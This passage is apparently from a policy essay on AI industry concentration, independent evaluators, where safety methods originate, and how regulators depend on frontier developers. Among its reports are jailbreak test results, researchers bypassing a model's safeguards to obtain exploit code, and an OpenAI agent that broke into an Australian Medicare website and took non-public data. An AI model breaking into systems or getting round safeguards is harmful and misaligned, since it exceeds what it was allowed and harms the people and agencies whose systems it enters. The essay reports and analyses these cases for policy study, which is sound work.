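Anthropic accepts part of the criticism about money. In its October announcement, it says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had announced a second team, from the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that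 pooled or government funding would be better.

Accenture has so many other clients that losing Anthropic would hardly threaten it. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reason to want the models to look safe. Together the two companies plan to spend about $400 million a year, far more than METR has raised. An evaluator that a developer pays could soon be much larger than METR, which refuses such payments.

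An experiment in India suggests that who pays auditors greatly affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies have similar incentives.

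Anthropic's proposals for legislation in June 2026 included a version of this remedy. They would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder, and would set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient. In his November essay, Amodei makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law. These proposals don't directly answer Karpf and Gyges, but they would meet the objection that a voluntary check is no check. Under the arrangement in place by then, the developer still chose its evaluators.

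Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Better funding would not solve this problem. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, while an AI evaluator has to rely mostly on judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. The November assessment improved access, but its heavy redactions kept much of the evidence from those researchers.

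METR's central role is also a concentration problem. The six people from METR working inside Anthropic may see more than anyone before them. But METR has also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the assessments of all four companies. In the formula, such a blind spot would raise the share of flaws that checkers miss together. Anthropic's work with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, should help. An agreement with Hugging Face, with which Anthropic has held early talks, would also help.

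### Whether checks improved while the frontier stayed concentrated

Outside checks mostly improved after 2024, even though the leading group of companies largely stopped changing, which suggests that concentration by itself does not weaken them. METR went from informal tests under non-disclosure agreements to working inside Anthropic. Four large companies opened their internal models to the same evaluator, and two direct rivals tested each other. Anthropic notes that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

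This is fairly strong evidence against the simple version of the argument. Having few developers may even have helped, because an organisation with about 35 employees could assess four companies in a month, but not forty.

The improvement in checks is weaker evidence about entrenchment. The leaders kept overtaking one another during this period, and they competed for researchers and customers who cared about safety. Amodei says that this kind of competition pushes companies to copy one another's good practices. If he is right, checks improved because the leaders could still lose their positions, and they might stop improving if a rule protected those positions. Frightening incidents and political pressure probably contributed as well, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to competition.

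The checks that companies control also improved the most. Users can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, but these models trail the best public ones by months and companies' internal ones by longer. Employees can still speak out and leave, at least until automation replaces them. Evaluators see the most, but they depend on the developer for access.

A company with competitors would risk losing staff and customers if it ended evaluators' access. An entrenched company would risk much less, so the access it gave while it had competitors is poor evidence of what it would allow afterwards. A legal duty to admit evaluators would protect their access better, provided the government was willing to enforce it against a company it might also depend on.

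## Whether new entrants bring safety advances

Independent checks can find flaws in a model, but preventing those flaws also requires new methods. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that control by a handful of large companies limits innovation, and that those companies may have little reason to fund safety research that could slow them down. If new safety methods tend to come from newcomers, a rule that keeps newcomers out could make AI more dangerous.

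The claim in *Beyond Monoliths* that new entrants bring safety advances is plausible, but it needs testing. This position paper has no data on who invents safety methods. More than half of its authors work for Martian, a company that routes users' questions among many models and would benefit from a less concentrated market. The paper also attributes rushed safety testing to fierce competition, and more entrants might make that problem worse.

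### Why an incumbent may have less to gain

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason to expect less innovation from a monopolist. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year, and an innovation would make the market worth 130 a year. If the incumbent develops it, the new profit replaces the old one, so the company gains only 30. An entrant that develops it and takes the whole market gains 130. If the research costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the entrant has a reason to pay for it.

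Economists call this the replacement effect. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that Arrow's argument rests on the strong assumptions that the inventor can permanently stop others from copying the invention and that nobody can challenge the monopolist, even with a new product.

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is protected from entry. Suppose the old product keeps some value after an entrant arrives, so the entrant earns 60 and the incumbent earns 40. The entrant would then pay up to 60 for the innovation. The incumbent would pay up to 90, because it would earn 130 if it got the innovation first and only 40 if the entrant did. The 30 difference between their bids is the profit that competition between them would destroy.

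That result assumes that whoever spends the most is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent again invests less than the entrant if research might fail and success would make the old product worthless. But Gilbert notes that the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as the entrant in some plausible examples where the old product remains a close substitute.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, an incumbent innovates to avoid being replaced. If a rule that raises costs removes that threat, the incumbent weighs the 130 it would earn by innovating against the 100 it already earns, as in Arrow's example. The replacement effect is therefore a better argument against entrenchment than against concentration, because even when there are only a few companies, they have a reason to innovate first if they can still lose their places.

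Safety methods don't fit the theory well because developers often publish them and rivals can copy them. Gilbert finds that without exclusive rights, more competition can weaken the incentive to do research. He also finds modest support for the idea that large companies gain more from improving their own processes, because they can apply the improvements to more output. For example, a method that cuts expected legal claims by one cent per query is worth $1 billion to a company that answers 100 billion queries, and $10 million to one that answers a billion. On this reasoning, a large incumbent should do more safety research than an entrant if it has to pay for the harm it causes.

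### Safety that buyers cannot see

A company can profit from a faster model because customers notice the speed, but they can't easily notice that a model is less likely to help somebody make a weapon, and most of them would not be victims of such a weapon. Suppose a safety method would win an entrant business worth 130 if every buyer could recognise the improvement. If only a tenth of that business comes from buyers who can recognise it, the method earns the entrant 13 and is not worth developing at a cost of 20, even though the entrant has no existing profit to lose.

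Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic research on how much care companies take. The less buyers can observe about a product's safety, the further companies' care tends to fall below what would be best for society. Market pressure to take care is even weaker when accidents hurt people who never bought the product. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for a larger role for insurers, but these findings come from earlier work by others.

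More companies would not necessarily improve safety. Safety research is mostly a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, and with more competitors, each company has fewer sales to recover it from. Trout also reports that a good reputation can make up for what buyers cannot see, but less well as the number of companies rises. He describes the effects of competition on product safety as mixed overall.

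Anything that makes safety visible should give entrants more reason to invent safety methods. Third-party evaluators could make it visible if buyers trusted them, and so could insurers that charged safer developers less.

### Where the main AI safety methods came from

The table lists six well-known methods. Newcomers had a part in three of them, but a hand-picked list cannot show how often newcomers innovate.

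| Method | First published | Origin | Position at the time | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | A newcomer and an established laboratory | Standard in chat models, alongside other training |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic | Entrant | Anthropic still trains on a constitution, and rivals use written rules too |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | Stanford researchers | Non-developer | Common in open-weight models |
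| Responsible scaling policies | September 2023 | Anthropic and ARC Evals (now METR) | Entrant and non-developer | Widespread, but with weaker promises |
| AI control | December 2023 | Redwood Research | Non-developer | Developers use and test related monitoring |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI | Incumbent | Part of OpenAI's training of reasoning models |

Learning from human feedback trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers or actions. In the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and pick the better one. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The paper was joint work between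 OpenAI, then less than two years old, and DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. Academic researchers had already been working on learning from preferences for several years.

The method spread because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT used the same method later that year. A known weakness of the method is that people tend to reward answers that please them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

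Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback on harmful answers with a written list of principles. The model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. The model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and those comparisons replace human choices in further training. Anthropic was less than two years old when it published the method and had not yet released Claude to the public. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants.

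Constitutional AI is the clearest case of a training method from an entrant, but it is hard to say what would have happened without Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper while at OpenAI. He and the colleagues who left with him might have developed constitutional AI there, perhaps more slowly.

The responsible scaling policy is better evidence that entry matters. A company with such a policy tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits in advance to stronger safeguards as those abilities increase, or to a pause if it does not have the safeguards. Only a company's leaders can make that commitment, whereas researchers can invent a training method wherever they work. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 with help from ARC Evals, which did not build models. OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its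 Frontier Safety Framework.

Competition was probably not the only reason for this spread. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish one.

The commitments became weaker as they spread. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had introduced an unconditional promise to pause when it was a new entrant, but it gave up that promise in February 2026, partly because a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors kept going. It kept the testing and began publishing regular risk reports, including the ones METR reviewed.

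### Safety work by incumbents and outsiders

Incumbents have continued to invent safety methods. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. In early 2025 Anthropic, by then one of the four leaders, published a system of classifiers that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent, an increase that a company with large revenues can absorb more easily.

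This work is evidence against the idea that incumbents stop innovating once they lead. It is weaker evidence about entrenched incumbents, because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard with each other at the time. Incumbents can also abandon safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling very advanced AI, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

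Judging by the table, groups that build no frontier models have contributed at least as much to safety as new entrants have. Direct preference optimisation made learning from human choices simpler and reduced the computing power required by removing the need for a separate network that predicts those choices. AI control is the study of how a developer can use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. These groups can work without building frontier models, but they need models to study, so a rule that drove out open-weight developers could hurt them more than a rule that stopped a fifth company from joining the leaders.

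Several recent entrants have had weaker safeguards than the companies they were trying to catch. xAI joined the leading group faster than any other company, but its rivals have not widely copied any safety method it produced. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. A day later, xAI released its next model without publishing a safety report.

In a test that Cisco published in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model blocked none of 50 harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26 per cent, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o let through 86 per cent, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from the long-established company Meta, let through 96 per cent. All these models are now old, and 50 requests is a small sample, so the test is weak evidence about entrants as a group. It does show that neither size nor experience guaranteed good safeguards.

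Anthropic is an unusual entrant because its founders made safety a main reason for starting the company. The replacement effect concerns profit, so it does not explain that choice. The next entrant might have similar aims, or it might try to catch up by using weaker safeguards. The record is a reason to keep entry possible, since an occasional entrant may resemble Anthropic, but it is no reason to expect that a typical entrant will improve safety.

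### A model in which lighter scrutiny helps newcomers in

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how an entrant could succeed by being less safe. In its model, the public and regulators watch a large incumbent more closely than a newcomer, so the incumbent has to give up more performance for safety.

Each company has a set of training examples. It labels some with the answer that is best for performance and the rest with the answer that is best for safety, then fits a simple statistical model to all of them. Putting more weight on safety makes the model perform worse, because the two sets of answers differ. The company uses as many performance labels as it can without breaking its safety limit. All customers then choose the model that performs best.

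The question is how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent. In the simplest case the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. Let L measure how far the best answers for safety and for performance differ, and let τ be the largest safety violation that the incumbent can risk. The incumbent's loss of performance is then

G = (√L − √τ)²

This loss comes from the safety labels, so more data cannot reduce it. The entrant's loss comes only from having too little data, and it shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is how quickly extra data reduces the loss. The entrant catches up when its loss falls to G, so the data it needs is proportional to G^(−1/ν).

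Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier research on language models. The table applies their formula with L set to 1 and compares each amount of data with the amount needed under the strictest limit.

| Incumbent's safety limit (τ) | Incumbent's performance labels | Incumbent's loss (G) | Data the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 | 3.7 |
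| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 | 220 |

The entrant always needs only a finite amount of data, even though the incumbent has unlimited data. It needs much less when the incumbent is under strict scrutiny.

When the incumbent's data is limited, the entrant's advantage also grows with the incumbent's size. At first, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. Past a certain size, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the entrant's requirement only 5.6-fold (10^0.75), and eventually further increases do not raise it at all.

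Jagadeesan and colleagues then give the entrant a safety limit too, though a looser one. The closer the two limits are, the more data the entrant needs. Halving the difference between the losses they impose raises that amount about eightfold at first, and about fifteenfold when the difference is smaller. If the limits are equal, the entrant loses its advantage.

A safety rule that binds only the largest companies can help others catch up, which seems to answer the worry that safety rules entrench incumbents. But Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that entry reduces safety and leads to a "race to the bottom". The newcomer in their model brings no new safety ideas and wins customers by taking risks that the incumbent cannot.

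The model also weakens the hope that entrants will invent better methods. A method that made models safer with less loss of performance would bring the two sets of best answers closer together. L would fall, the incumbent would lose less performance, and the entrant would need more data. The company under the strictest scrutiny would therefore gain the most from such a method, while an entrant that benefited from light scrutiny might prefer that nobody found it.

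Several simplifications limit how well the model applies to real companies. It measures the barrier to entry only in data, although chips and researchers may matter more. It leaves out customers who will pay for safety, and it does not cover whether the entrant survives. Cautious customers may also trust a newcomer less than a famous company, which would reverse the central assumption.

### When incumbents buy a rival and end its project

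An incumbent that fears a new product can also buy the company developing it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied how often pharmaceutical companies do this to stop a competing drug. In one example, Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it.

Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over about 25 years. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue than acquired projects without an overlap. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the acquisitions.

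The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents were far from expiring. Both facts fit the replacement effect, because those buyers had the most profit to protect. The deals also clustered just below the size that companies had to report to the US antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a competing project.

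This is strong evidence that incumbents sometimes suppress innovation, but most of the acquisitions had other purposes. The overall effect on society is also unclear, because the prospect of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start projects, even if some buyers then end them.

An AI company would find it harder to suppress a safety method than a drug company would a drug. Researchers often publish such methods before anyone buys their company, and a rival can use the paper without a licence. Staff can also take their knowledge elsewhere, and in the drug study only 22 per cent of the acquired companies' inventors ended up working for the buyer. A purchase could even help a good method spread, if the buyer were a large developer that used it on all its models.

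The danger is greater for methods that depend on a different kind of AI. If a start-up were building a system that was easier to inspect but competed with a leader's main product, the leader could buy the start-up and end the project before anyone had shown that the system worked at scale. Nobody seems to have counted such cases in AI, so the figures from the drug industry show that the danger is real but not how common it is in AI.

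### What cars show about invention and adoption

A safety method does little good until companies use it, and the airbag shows how long that can take. The American engineer John Hetrick patented an inflatable cushion for cars in the early 1950s. General Motors, the largest American carmaker, was the first to put a substantial number of airbags on the road. According to *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977), about 11,000 General Motors cars with airbags were in use, including some in a trial fleet. They had covered more than 400 million miles, which was still too little to measure the safety benefit reliably. General Motors stopped offering airbags after the 1976 model year.

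*Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) describes how airbags became standard in American cars. Mercedes-Benz brought them back to the American market as an option in 1984. That year the government required carmakers to phase in some form of automatic protection, but many chose automatic seat belts because they were cheaper. The industry argued for years that airbags would cost too much. The three big American carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in every new passenger car from September 1997.

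Abeles and colleagues wrote their study for a California regulator that was preparing rules for carmakers, so their finding that the airbag rules hardly affected sales suited the regulator. The dates and sales figures do not depend on that finding.

The airbag is evidence against the idea that safety advances come mainly from new entrants. Its inventor did not make cars, and the companies that first sold airbags were long established. In the 1990 model year, American carmakers put airbags in a third of the cars they sold in the United States, while Japanese carmakers, which had entered that market more recently, put them in 6 per cent. Two years later, the Japanese carmakers' proportion was slightly higher.

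Competition from Japanese carmakers may still have improved safety. Abeles and colleagues mention a suggestion that American carmakers adopted airbags quickly in 1990 to stand out from their Japanese rivals. If so, the newcomers did it by pushing incumbents to use a technology that General Motors had sold and dropped 14 years earlier. This is close to Gilbert and Newbery's mechanism, applied to adoption instead of invention. The pressure worked when buyers had begun to care about safety. Fewer than a tenth of them ranked it first in the 1980s, but about a third did in the 1990s.

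Seat belts show how much adoption can matter compared with a better invention. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car by 45 per cent. Only about 11 per cent of Americans wore one around 1980, although most cars had them. If people who wear belts have the same crashes as everyone else, the share of deaths that belts prevent is

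share prevented = share of people using belts × reduction in risk for each user

When 11 per cent of people wear seat belts, the belts prevent about 5 per cent of deaths. An improved belt that cut the risk by 60 per cent would raise that only to 6.6 per cent. If 86 per cent of people wear the ordinary belt, as Americans did by 2012, it prevents about 39 per cent of deaths. Kahane reports that the largest increase in use, from 14 to 42 per cent, came between 1984 and 1987, as 29 states began to require belts.

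The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose an entrant with 5 per cent of all use invents a method that halves the harm its models do. If harm is proportional to use, total harm falls by 2.5 per cent. If companies with 90 per cent of use adopt a weaker method that cuts their models' harm by 20 per cent, total harm falls by 18 per cent. An entrant's invention therefore matters mainly if larger companies copy it.

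The AI methods that spread most easily had benefits that companies could sell. Learning from human feedback made chatbots pleasant to use, so developers adopted it without any law requiring it. Customers see much less benefit from AI control, and monitoring costs money every time a model runs. Developers quickly adopted scaling policies on paper, but pausing as the policies promised could make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic dropped that promise. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide how strict those frameworks should be.

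## How regulators come to depend on a few firms

A law like California's SB 53 works only if someone finds out whether developers follow their safety frameworks and penalises those that don't. To do this, a government must know what happens inside the companies and be able to bear the consequences of punishing them. If it depends on the companies for either, they gain influence over how it regulates them, even without lobbying.

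### Four kinds of dependence

Regulators may depend on companies for information because developers run unreleased models on computers they control. An agency learns about a model or an accident only if the developer tells it, a law forces disclosure, or an employee talks.

Regulators may also depend on companies for expertise. Most people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities work for a developer, or could do so for several times a government salary. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Officials who hope to join a developer later have a reason not to offend it. As with outside evaluators, that reason is stronger when few companies are hiring.

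Regulators can also come to depend on leading firms for standards. An agency deciding how strong a safeguard should be usually starts from a draft, and the companies that already have safeguards can write one soonest. Even a technically sound draft may treat those companies' methods as normal, which makes an entrant with a different method look unsafe.

Finally, a government may depend on the companies' products. If hospitals, banks and government offices use a model, banning it interrupts their work.

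Having few companies does not worsen all four kinds of dependence. An agency that watches three companies has fewer accounts to compare, but it can study each company more closely. Having few companies more clearly worsens the agency's dependence on their products.

### What it costs to suspend a supplier

Suppose n companies supply equal shares of a country's AI and the government suspends one. Supply falls by 1/n, and each remaining company must raise its output by 1/(n − 1) to make up the loss. If they can raise it only by a fraction k, the shortage is

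1/n − k × (1 − 1/n)

or zero if that is negative. In the table, k is 10 per cent.

| Equal suppliers | Supply removed | Increase needed from the others | Shortage if they can add 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| 15 | 7% | 7% | None |

If each percentage point of shortage costs users $100 million, a suspension costs them about $2.7 billion when there are three suppliers and nothing when there are fifteen. A regulator that expects a company's safety fault to cause $1 billion of harm would suspend the company if it were one of fifteen suppliers, but not if it were one of three. A company in the three-supplier market can make the same calculation, so it has less reason to fix the fault.

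The example applies only to severe penalties. A fine does not reduce supply, and if the regulator suspends only the newest model, users can go back to the previous one and lose only the newer model's improvements.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic, one of its few suppliers, a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, so a replacement was available at once, at least contractually. But the department was punishing a company for withholding a service. If a supplier had instead been careless about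 safety, the department might be much more reluctant to give up a service it wanted.

### Testing that needs the company's consent

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing AI in November 2023, when leading companies promised to let governments test models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of the companies had not yet given the British institute that access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

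In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's tests had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf. When combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. So a government tester can have enough expertise to be useful to a frontier company.

In 2026 both governments helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the two governments, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Three days after the launch, the US government still ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model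 from foreign users. Months of cooperation had not led to agreement on what test result would justify stopping a release.

The public also learned the government testers' opinion from the company they had tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The judgement may be correct, but it would be more reassuring if CAISI had published it with the evidence.

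### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump tried to make such testing more regular with an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it is not a licensing requirement. It also tells officials to design the framework with AI developers, so the companies helped write the procedure for reviewing their own models.

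Companies seem to have influenced the order itself. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days for review and that some industry officials wanted 14. CyberScoop also reported that industry supporters who feared delays had heavily shaped the order. The final review period was shorter than the draft's but longer than some companies wanted. This influence is not necessarily harmful, since a shorter review also lets the people who defend computer systems get new tools sooner.

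Officials completed the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had made the longer argument earlier for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration gave it the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that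 these steps together amount to a licence that Congress never authorised. A president could use it to approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report that officials were taking over the companies' choice of who gets early access.

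If Conner is right, the secrecy favours incumbents. A company that helped to design the framework has a good idea of what officials will ask for and how long they will take. An entrant and its investors have to guess. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government could keep its tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

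### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June is evidence that the government is not helpless without its AI companies. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. Both models were unavailable for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. According to Bove, Amodei had earlier resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic, which was worth almost $1 trillion, publicly disagreed with the order but complied within hours.

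Having few companies probably made this a little easier. One letter was enough because both models were closed, and Anthropic held the only copies or controlled access to them through cloud companies. The department could have sent the same letter to one of fifteen closed developers, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The number of companies mattered more afterwards. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later without any order, and with two companies cooperating, the government had influence over much of frontier AI in the United States.

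The withdrawal also caused unusually little disruption. Both models were three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Suspending a model that hospitals had relied on for two years would be a much better test of the supplier example.

The government controlled the release, but it relied on companies to tell it what the danger was. It acted after learning of a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also makes its own models. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same code. If so, the order kept people from using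 Fable 5 for something they could easily do with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it.

Safety may not have been the main reason for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) raises the possibility that officials were continuing the feud over military use and were not seriously alarmed by the model. If so, the episode is evidence of presidential power over a company, but much weaker evidence that the government can regulate AI safety independently.

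The settlement gave the government more access and also made it more reliant on the company. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department based its decision to lift the controls on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks and to work with officials on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised technical staff to work beside government evaluators, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and evaluations that officials could apply to the whole industry. A government that accepts all this will know more about frontier AI, but it will also be using one developer's staff, computers and tests to supervise that developer and its competitors.

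Anthropic also began drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored low on the first, since Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models could do the same. Companies that draft a standard can favour themselves in this way without being dishonest, because they naturally start from the cases in which they believe they were right. Anthropic did invite other developers to join, and asked for binding rules that apply equally to all of them.

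The firms also depend on the government. Bove reports that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult while the government might switch off its models. Other companies did not get what they wanted either, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes some in the industry as longing for the Biden administration's style of regulation. An industry that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to have chosen what Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene in one company at a time without clear rules.

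### The breach that Australia learned of twelve weeks later

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

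| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of it | 92 |

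For most of this time OpenAI itself apparently didn't know about the incident. It found it in a review of billions of agent runs, then waited at least 29 days before writing to an inbox meant for tips from the public. In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese had complained about the delay in disclosure. After OpenAI wrote, his government took another nine days to pass the news to his office.

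The breach clearly shows a government agency depending on a company for information. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion into its own website and could learn about it only from the company whose agent was responsible. The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI concluded from this year's containment failures that voluntary reporting was not enough and that governments needed mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

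The Australian case is much weaker evidence that the number of companies matters. With fifteen frontier developers, Australia would still have depended on each one to report its own agents' behaviour, and a small developer might have had no team to search billions of runs. The delay came from the lack of a duty to report quickly and from slow handling of messages. Entrenchment would matter if Australia wanted to punish a company that refused to cooperate. Suppose the country provides 2 per cent of a developer's revenue and gets a third of its AI from that developer. Ending the relationship would then hurt Australia far more than the company.

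### Europe's powers to compel and fine

The European Union is better placed because its market is larger and its law does not rely on consent. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. A fine leaves the company's models on the market, so the Commission can impose one almost as easily when the company has few competitors. A ban would still hurt Europe if few other companies offered a comparable model.

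In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could mean it does not cover accidents during internal testing.

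These powers reduce the Commission's dependence on companies for information only if officials know what to ask for. Both companies had disclosed the escapes that led to the inquiries. The Commission can demand more details about a known incident, but it may still need the company, an evaluator or a victim to tell it that one has occurred.

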